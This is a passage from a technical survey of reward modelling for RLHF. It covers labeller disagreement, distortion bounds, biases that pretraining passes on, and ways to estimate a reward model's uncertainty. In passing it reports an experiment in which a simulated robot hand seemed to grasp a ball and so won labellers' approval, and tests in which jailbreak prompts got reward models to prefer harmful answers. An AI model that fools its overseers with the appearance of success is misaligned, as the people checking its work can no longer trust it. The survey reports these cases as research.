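Borda count can also rank responses differently from average utility, where utility is how much a given person values a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from richer families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. Suppose 80% of users prefer an answer without the grant by 1, and 20% prefer an answer with it by 6. Including the grant is then better by 0.4 on average. But labellers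 choose the answer without it 59% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.34 in favour of leaving it out. If the grant mattered ten times as much to the poorer students, the labels would hardly change, because those students already choose the answer with it more than 99% of the time.

Aiyer and Shao give the general reason in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). Asking more people to compare two options, once each, reveals the average of the sigmoids of their utility gaps. The difference in average utility is the average of the gaps themselves, and the two averages can favour different options.

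Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count limits their influence. Averaging utilities also requires measuring them on a common scale across people, but the gap of 6 in the numerical example could reflect careful labelling rather than strong feeling. More generally, it is hard to separate what people value from how well they choose.

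The two rankings agree if hidden context acts on every response as independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons.

### Scores with a spread

Their remedy is a reward model that returns a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of choosing A becomes

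$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, as before. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 89% of the variance in scores when they trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 77% on the harmlessness labels alone. On the combined data, with the criterion for each pair hidden, this fell to 53%, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

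They then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts. The second version did so for 32% when they ranked answers by mean score, but for 13% when they ranked them cautiously, by a score near the bottom of each answer's distribution. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

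Siththaranjan and colleagues state that this spread represents hidden context, not limited data, and that it can remain with infinitely many labels. It is closer to aleatoric uncertainty and is not the width of a posterior. A response that nobody has compared could get a narrower distribution than one that thousands of labellers have disagreed about. The formula also treats the two scores as independent draws, although the same person judges both responses.

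### How much average utility can suffer

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility can be lost by ignoring differences between labellers. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

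Their assumptions are generous to Bradley-Terry. Each user follows it exactly, with their own utilities between 0 and 1 and a reliability $\beta$ that everyone shares. The main analysis concerns a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, and the two responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution. Even so, if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

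$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If users choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 4.6 and the bound is about 2.3. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from every response except the special one. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so the labels don't reveal which response is special. Yet its average utility is about 2.3 times that of the others.

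RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher than this bound. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, it is at most the bound's square, which is 5.5 in the example. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. The example that proves this has three responses, and nearly all comparisons involve one that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of comparisons between the other two responses, and the KL limit then forces the policy to choose between those two. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion can be unbounded for any $\beta$ if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

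These are worst cases, and the exponential one arises only when the compared responses differ greatly from those the reference policy would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. The result is therefore most worrying for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting a reward, attains the lower bound in all these settings. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in an average comparison. Because it works with win rates directly, it can handle cyclic preferences, but it provides no reward function over which to define a posterior.

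Knowing which groups a user belongs to can help further. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on these groups and extends the same guarantee to every group at once. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The worst-case bound cannot improve if group membership gives no information about preferences.

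### Labellers who misjudge what they see

Labellers can also agree about what they want but misjudge what they are seeing. In an early robotics experiment, people watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. A standard reward model treats this approval as evidence that holding the hand in front of the ball is good. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing the approval to the behaviour the labeller believed they saw.

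In their model, behaviour has features of varying strength, and each feature has an unknown reward. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of these rewards weighted by the real strengths of the features. The labeller's score is the same sum with the strengths the labeller believes are present. Lang and Forré mostly assume that labellers report this score directly, and treat choices between pairs in an appendix. A developer who knows the beliefs can then solve for the rewards, up to the ambiguity

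$$\Lambda\big(\ker(\mathcal{E})\cap\mathcal{V}\big)$$

The matrix $\mathcal{E}$ maps feature rewards to the labeller's scores, and its kernel, $\ker(\mathcal{E})$, contains every change to the rewards that leaves all those scores unchanged. $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of feature rewards that the developer considers possible, and $\Lambda$ maps feature rewards to true values. Any difference in true value that would not affect the scores therefore remains unknown.

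One of their examples concerns code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A labeller scores four samples but misses a vulnerability in one and scores it as ordinary valid code. A model that ignores the labeller's beliefs would wrongly infer that vulnerabilities have a reward of exactly zero. If the model accounts for what the labeller missed, the scores provide no information about the reward for vulnerabilities, which could be anything. In Bayesian terms, the posterior for that reward stays at the prior.

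Adding a fifth sample with a vulnerability that the labeller notices removes the ambiguity, even though the labeller still misses the other vulnerability. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the labeller has believed they saw. If no labeller ever notices a flaw, modelling their beliefs can only show that their choices don't determine the flaw's reward, unless the developer already knows how that reward relates to the others.

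Developers won't know labellers' beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the true one allows. The broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

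*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a labeller's beliefs about what an agent will do after the action being judged. If a wrong belief shifts the action's apparent value by $\delta$, the policy learned from noiseless labels can lose up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in value, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100\delta$.

### What a richer likelihood costs

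A Bayesian can reply that these are faults of one likelihood. The model can include labellers' groups, error rates and beliefs as further unknowns, inferred along with the reward. In the poem example, a likelihood with two groups and a fixed error rate would fit all three win rates exactly. It would return one ranking for each group, and the developer would still have to decide whose ranking counts.

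The reply is right in principle, but each repair requires information that ordinary preference data may not contain. Barnett and colleagues' convergence proof requires the developer to know each labeller's error rate. Brodkey and colleagues' repair requires knowing which groups users belong to. If the groups are hidden, the developer has to infer them from the pattern of win rates, and there may be too few win rates to do so.

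For $n$ responses to a prompt, pooled comparisons give $n(n-1)/2$ win rates, while a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups of unknown size has $2(n-1)+1$ unknown parameters. There are at least as many win rates as unknowns only when $n \geq 5$, and many datasets compare just two responses per prompt. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that mixtures of two such groups are generically identifiable, meaning that exact win rates for enough items determine the parameters except in rare special cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that hidden labeller types in general cannot be identified from pairwise choices without rankings of three or more responses. The 2022 result depends on assuming exactly two groups, each of which follows Bradley-Terry.

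Asking the same person repeatedly helps more than asking new people, because the groups can be detected from repeated labels but not from single ones. In the Pell Grant example, a labeller who has once chosen the answer with the grant would choose it again with probability 0.62, whereas a model with one shared reward predicts 0.41. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must resolve.

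Existing data rarely has this form. Aiyer and Shao count 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users in an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and the votes did not generally repeat a comparison. Their proof also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it adds no information, so a likelihood that counts each repeat as new evidence would again make the posterior too narrow.

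## What pretraining contributes as a prior

Most comparisons in a language-model dataset have a single label, and most possible responses have none. With so few labels, the posterior stays close to the prior. Few developers write down a prior, but nearly all start from a pretrained language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text which words and ideas go together. Before it is trained on any comparisons, this model is already set up to extend a label to some new responses more than to others, which is roughly what a prior does.

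### Weights and functions

The Gaussian that weight decay implies is a prior over weights. Beliefs about preferences concern functions, meaning which responses score higher than which. If $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, a prior $p(\theta)$ over weights induces a prior over functions:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

This is the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior computes $f$.

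Even when developers train only the last layer, the same prior over weights can produce different priors over rewards, depending on the base model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features $\phi(y)$ and every weight has the same Gaussian prior with mean zero. The prior correlation between the reward gaps of two pairs then equals the cosine of the angle between their feature differences. For example, one pair might be the answers "freedom" and "love", and the other might be career advice that stresses independence and advice that stresses family. If a base model represents these two contrasts similarly, with a cosine of 0.8 and differences of equal length, learning that the first gap is 1 raises the expected second gap from 0 to 0.8. If the cosine is 0 in another base model, the expected second gap stays at 0.

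The induced prior is harder to predict in a deep network. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) raises the possibility that a standard Gaussian prior over weights puts much of its probability on undesirable functions. Changing the shape of the weight prior may not help much. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tried four families of weight prior on image classifiers and found that the choice barely affected performance, while the method of approximating the posterior mattered much more.

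A developer can put pretraining into the prior explicitly. *Enhancing Transfer Learning with Flexible Nonparametric Posterior Sampling* (2024) describes the simplest way, a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) instead takes an approximate posterior from the original task, which also indicates which directions in weight space are likely to hold good solutions, and rescales it because the new task differs. *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (2024) points out that widening such a prior without limit makes it flat and recovers ordinary fine-tuning, where pretraining only supplies the starting weights.

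Starting weights can still act partly like a prior. In a linear model, gradient descent never moves the weights in directions that no comparison involves, just as a prior centred on them would leave the posterior mean unchanged in those directions. But this resemblance depends on when training stops, whereas a true prior's influence depends on the number of labels. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites a proof that a linear classifier trained on separable data converges to the solution with the widest margin, wherever it started.

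### Inherited leanings toward agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used 54 questions, half of them like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking about the worst thing. Each model scored 263 words as answers. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" or "family").

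When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43). Both reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so they cannot come from one family scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. In a second dictionary, of words for five moral foundations, Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher as the best thing, but only the difference for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

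Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole shared vocabulary, Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five and none. The ten models also differ in size, and their developers did not all use the same data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion.

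Christian and colleagues found stronger evidence in the language models themselves. The log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers show the same split. It appears in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so later preference training cannot be its only source.

They then compared the two models on all of the roughly 85,500 tokens that their vocabularies share. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, its score is

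$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The difference of logarithms is, up to scale and a constant, the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under KL-penalised training. The factor in front stops tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the list. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap between them mostly grew with model size.

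### How much preference data shrinks the gap

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B to isolate the effect of the base model, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. On Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the first saved checkpoint, after 16,000 comparisons. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

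When reward models were trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. Even that was not enough for Qwen 2.5 3B, a third base model that leans toward communion more strongly than Gemma. Other developers' reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

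Overturning a mild leaning should take far fewer than a hundred thousand comparisons if they bear on it directly. Suppose one prior puts the reward gap between "freedom" and "love" at 1 and another puts it at −1, each with standard deviation 1, and labellers who compare the two words directly split evenly. After 100 such labels, the two posterior modes would be less than 0.1 apart. The leaning therefore probably lasted because few of the comparisons bore on it, not because the implied prior was especially narrow.

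Qwen's gap did not narrow during training on Skywork, and may have widened. The same labels can make two reward models diverge if their features generalise differently, as in the career-advice example. So the base model can affect what a reward model learns from each label as well as where it starts. The training runs are limited evidence, since they used small models and tracked the answers to one question.

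### Does gradient descent sample from a posterior?

A more ambitious argument is that training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time, roughly draws a function from a Bayesian posterior. The prior $P(f)$ is the probability that a network with randomly initialised weights computes the function $f$. If the argument held for reward models, it would justify treating one trained network as a random draw from the posterior.

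Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function $f$, given a training set $S$. One is the probability $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid S)$ that training ends at $f$. The other is the Bayesian posterior. They assumed labels without noise, so a function that gets any training example wrong has posterior probability zero, and for the rest

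$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. This is also the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$, given that it fits the training set.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained each network on the same 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. They defined a "function" as a network's answers on 100 test images, so about $10^{30}$ functions are consistent with the training set. Guessing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they drew the Bayesian sample from a Gaussian process, which describes such networks in the limit of infinite width.

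The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling, and the two methods' probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the Bayesian sample. Results were similar for other small networks on pictures of clothing and on film reviews. With cross-entropy loss, which reward models use, the probabilities matched less closely, possibly because the calculation needed a further approximation. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior, which strongly favours simple functions, explains most of why such networks generalise.

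A factor of ten is tiny on a scale of $10^{30}$, but it is large for estimating uncertainty, since it could turn a probability of 4% into 40%. The agreement is not exact in theory either. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that training every layer of an infinitely wide network by SGD with squared loss gives results that do not follow a Gaussian-process posterior. Training only the last layer from random weights does give exact posterior samples if the labels are free of noise, a special case that *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also derives.

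The randomness in SGD does not supply the missing posterior either. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a posterior over weights if its noise were constant, equally strong in every direction and of the right overall scale. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say the claim that SGD literally samples from a posterior is likely false for real networks. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior probability.

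Peleg and Hein later compared SGD directly with random guessing. They kept 2,000 randomly drawn networks that fitted 16 images of zeros and sevens, and these averaged about 83% accuracy on new images, while networks trained by SGD reached 96.3%. An earlier study had found no such difference, which Peleg and Hein attribute to badly chosen starting weights that made SGD stop improving early. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that random guessing generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper.

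*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. For networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, it uses a method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical network that fits the data would generalise. The table gives test accuracy for the paper's basic network on handwritten digits.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
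|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank with more data in most of their other tests, which fits the close agreement Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images. A reward model may train on 100,000 comparisons of which only a few are relevant to a particular question. On such questions it may be closer to the top row of the table, where gradient descent and random sampling differ most.

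### From random weights to pretrained ones

In these experiments the prior comes from many random starting points. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, not random ones. Every reward model built on Gemma 2 2B starts from the same weights, apart from the new output layer and any small adapter matrices. Repeated runs vary the output layer and the order of the data but never the inherited leaning toward communion, so there is a limit to how well an ensemble on one base model can measure uncertainty. The sampling argument would apply in full only if the starting points were many separately pretrained models whose variety matched a sensible prior. Repeating the original experiment this way would take thousands of pretraining runs.

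The argument applies best when developers freeze the pretrained network and train only a randomly initialised last layer. With squared loss and noise-free numerical targets, each run would be an exact draw from a posterior over linear functions of the pretrained features. But preference labels are noisy choices. Mingard and colleagues trained until the network fitted every label, whereas a posterior with a Bradley-Terry likelihood treats some labels as mistakes. To sample from that posterior, the training loss and stopping rule would have to reproduce the right amount of doubt about each label.

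If training also changes the deeper layers, the theory requires the network to stay nearly linear in its weights. Malladi and colleagues found on 14 language tasks that fine-tuning often behaves this way when a prompt turns the task into filling in a missing word. Their theoretical condition cannot hold when the output layer is randomly initialised, as it is in most reward models, because even a perfect pretrained model then begins with large errors. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights limits how far the weights can move. Without the penalty, the paper's bound keeps growing with training time. Even if the network were exactly linear in its weights, training all its layers would not sample from the posterior.

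The infinite-width theory also leaves out much of what makes pretraining useful. Transfer from pretraining depends on learned features, and *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that networks in the standard infinite-width limits learn none. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that small transformers can match exact posterior predictions on controlled tasks, but that this does not show that gradient training is Bayesian updating over weights.

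### Whether "prior" is the right word

A developer who switches from Llama to Gemma for a more convenient licence changes the reward model's starting assumptions without changing any of their own beliefs about labellers. Pretraining adjusts a network to predict text, so these assumptions reflect how often people write things in the documents each company collected, not what anyone believes about labellers. They also come with no measure of uncertainty that the developer could use to work out how many labels should overturn them.

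One argument for calling pretraining a prior is that text is evidence about preferences. People wrote most of it, and what they praise or complain about is related to what they would choose. Statisticians also often pick a prior because it predicts well, whether or not anyone believes it, and pretraining has a good claim by that standard. Malladi and colleagues remark that fine-tuning a model with 100 million or more parameters on a couple of dozen examples often doesn't lead to overfitting. This would be hard to explain if the starting point contributed nothing.

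But accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't show that the prior is reliable elsewhere. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested all rank near the top of the same benchmark, yet they differ systematically on agency and communion, which the benchmark doesn't test.

Pretraining helps when responses that are similar as text are also similar in value. A label that favours one polite correction can then raise the scores of thousands of others, and the network doesn't have to learn English from comparisons. If the base model already gets most pairs right, choosing carefully which pairs to label adds less. Pretraining hurts when a small difference in text makes a large difference in value, as with two programs that are identical except for one missing security check, or when a false claim is common in text because many people repeat it. Labels can correct these errors only if the dataset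 contains comparisons that expose them.

Developers can check whether the preference labels determined a reward model's rankings by training two reward models on the same comparisons, each starting from an unrelated base model. Where the two models rank responses differently, the labels did not determine the ranking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels did determine it, because different companies' base models learn from much of the same text.

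## Methods that approximate a posterior, and how well their uncertainty tracks error

Comparing two reward models can show that the preference labels don't determine a ranking, but two scores are too few to measure how uncertain that ranking is. A posterior would measure this, but nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with billions of weights. Most approximations keep several networks as samples or fit a Gaussian to a small part of one network. Each method treats only some parts of the network as uncertain, so its uncertainty estimates can reveal only some errors.

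### Ensembles

An ensemble uses each of its $K$ trained members as one sample. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward estimate $\bar r$ is the average of the members' scores $r_k$, and the uncertainty $u$ is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y),\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built each ensemble member from a full copy of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuned all the copy's weights. For each member, they randomly counted each comparison either twice or not at all. An ensemble of $K$ members needs $K$ times the training compute and storage of a single reward model.

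Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce storage by keeping the pretrained weights fixed and adding small trainable matrices, so each ensemble member needs only its own matrices. *RewardUQ* uses eight such adapters. Another type of ensemble needs less compute because it freezes the language model and trains only small heads on its last-layer features. The large network then runs once per response, regardless of the number of heads. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats picking one head at random as sampling from the posterior.

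Small ensembles give a noisy estimate of $u$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the estimated variance is typically off by about 70% with 5 members, 32% with 20 and 14% with 100. But more members did not always help in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) tried ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 on a language task and got the best results with 10, although larger ensembles were expected to do better in general.

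If every member converged on the same answer, $u$ would be zero however few labels there were. Both *RewardUQ* and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* therefore penalise each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. In a simple case, this penalty produces too little spread. Suppose the only unknown is one reward gap with a standard normal prior, and it is measured directly once, with noise of standard deviation 1. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. A member that starts from its own draw from the prior ends halfway between that draw and the measurement, so the standard deviation across members is only 0.50. Adding fresh noise of standard deviation 1 to each member's copy of the measurement raises it to 0.71, matching the exact posterior. Gleave and Irving's random reweighting of the comparisons supplies roughly this noise, but the head ensembles in *RewardUQ*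 use the penalty without it.

The size of the penalty sets the prior, and *RewardUQ* tuned it on validation data. The best value was zero for two of the ten base models, which leaves those ensembles with no explicit prior.

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each member's scores, which can make $u$ far too large. Suppose three members score responses A and B as (5, 4), (0, −1) and (−5, −6). All three score A higher by 1, but the standard deviation of each response's score is 5. *RewardUQ* puts an interval of $\bar r \pm 2u$ around each ensemble score and compares the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's. In the example, this allows any gap from −19 to 21, so the probability of choosing A could be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

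*RewardUQ* prevents this by penalising the squared sum of each pair's scores. The penalty pulls all three members toward scores of 0.5 and −0.5, where their apparent disagreement vanishes. Even without the penalty, the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores is zero in the example.

### Fixed random networks as a prior

An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input $z$, called the epistemic index, and each value of $z$ gives a different reward function $r_\theta(x,y\mid z)$. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which $z$ picks a member. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) trains such a network by minimising

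$$\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(\theta\mid z)\big]$$

where $L(\theta\mid z)$ is the cross-entropy loss, summed over comparisons, for the reward function that $z$ selects, and $\theta_0$ is the vector of starting weights. Before training, a random $z$ gives a draw from a prior over reward functions. The penalty on distance from $\theta_0$ preserves some of that variety afterwards.

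Many ensembles also add the output of a different fixed random network to each trained network's output. The trained network learns to cancel the random output on labelled comparisons, but not on responses unlike any in the data. On those responses the random networks still differ, so the ensemble's predictions stay widely spread. The scale of the random outputs therefore acts as the width of the prior.

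*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model built on a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. It has one head that gives the ordinary reward estimate, 100 random "prior" networks that never change, and 100 trainable "differential" networks. Index 0 selects the ordinary estimate, and each index from 1 to 100 adds one prior network and one differential network. Asghari and colleagues report that the extra networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%. They freeze the language model while training the differential networks, so only the ordinary head's loss changes the shared features.

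EpiNet replaces the separate ensemble members with one small network that takes $z$ as an input, plus a fixed random part. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) notes that both parts must also take the raw input, which makes EpiNet hard to use with transformers. Networks that take last-layer features as input avoid this difficulty, but they don't model uncertainty in the features. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

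Good performance in use is indirect evidence that the spread of an approximate posterior is right. Asghari and colleagues judged their network by how well the resulting policy performed, and found large savings in labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that part of the benefit in its experiments came from the architecture and remained when examples were selected without regard to epistemic uncertainty.

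### A Gaussian around the trained head

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It starts at the posterior mode $\hat\theta$, the weights that minimise the negative log-posterior, and approximates the surface around that minimum by a quadratic:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D)\approx \text{constant}+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $\hat\theta$. There is no linear term because the slope at a minimum is zero. Exponentiating the negative of the right side gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Where the surface curves sharply, small changes in the weights make the data much less probable, so the posterior is narrow.

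The full Hessian is impractical even for small language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* uses a 70-million-parameter model, whose Hessian would have about $5\times10^{15}$ entries and take up about 20 petabytes. Calculating it would also require a pass over all the data, which grows as labels arrive, and the result might not be a valid inverse covariance. The paper instead uses the exact Hessian for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters.

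For a linear head, the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the vector of last-layer features. If $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that choice, then

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad \operatorname{Var}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$$

Here $1/\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight. The variance of the score gap between two responses has the same form, with their feature difference $d$ in place of $\phi$. Using $d$ also avoids the problem of uncentred scores, because anything the two feature vectors share cancels.

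Suppose there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and 100 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in the first feature and are equal in the second. If each $p_i$ is about 0.75, the entry of $H$ for the first feature is about 100 × 0.1875 + 1 = 19.75. The reward gap between two new responses that differ by 1 only in the first feature then has a standard deviation of about 0.23. If they differ by 1 only in the second feature, the standard deviation is still 1, as it was under the prior.

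*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$. They change whenever the head changes, so keeping them would require recalculating the whole sum after each update. No factor can exceed one quarter, so leaving them out gives every comparison at least four times its proper weight. In the example, this reduces the standard deviation for the first feature from 0.23 to 0.10. As written, the formulas in *RewardUQ* also use the same $\lambda$ with an averaged loss to find the mode and with a summed Hessian to find the width, so the prior used for the mode is $n$ times as precise as the one used for the width.

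Even the exact formula would miss uncertainty about differences that the features don't capture. If two responses have the same features, $d$ is zero and the method treats their rewards as equal with no uncertainty, however few labels there are. Two programs that differ only in a missing security check may have nearly identical features, and the method would then assign almost no uncertainty to the difference between their rewards.

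### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units. Developers normally use it only during training, but they can also leave it on afterwards and score each response several times, with different units switched off each time. This produces samples while requiring only one network to be trained.

*RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the Bradley-Terry model to a policy's implicit reward, without a separate reward model. With the KL penalty size $\tau$, this reward is

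$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

*RewardUQ* drops units just before the policy's final layer and uses 20 random subsets, with dropout rates between 1% and 10%.

This spread is only weakly connected to the amount of data. In a linear head with a dropout rate $q$, where unit $j$ contributes $c_j$ to the gap between two responses, the variance of the gap is $\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j c_j^2$. The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, though it can affect the contributions. With $q=0.1$, a gap of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.33 if it comes from a single unit and 0.03 if it comes equally from 100 units. Two equal gaps learned from the same number of labels can therefore have different spreads, depending on how the network distributes its calculation across units.

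### Filtering in a subspace

An ensemble or a Laplace approximation normally needs retraining when new labels arrive. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this with PreferenceEKF, which updates a Gaussian belief about the network's weights after each comparison. The method is named after the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, and it treats each label as a noisy measurement of the weights.

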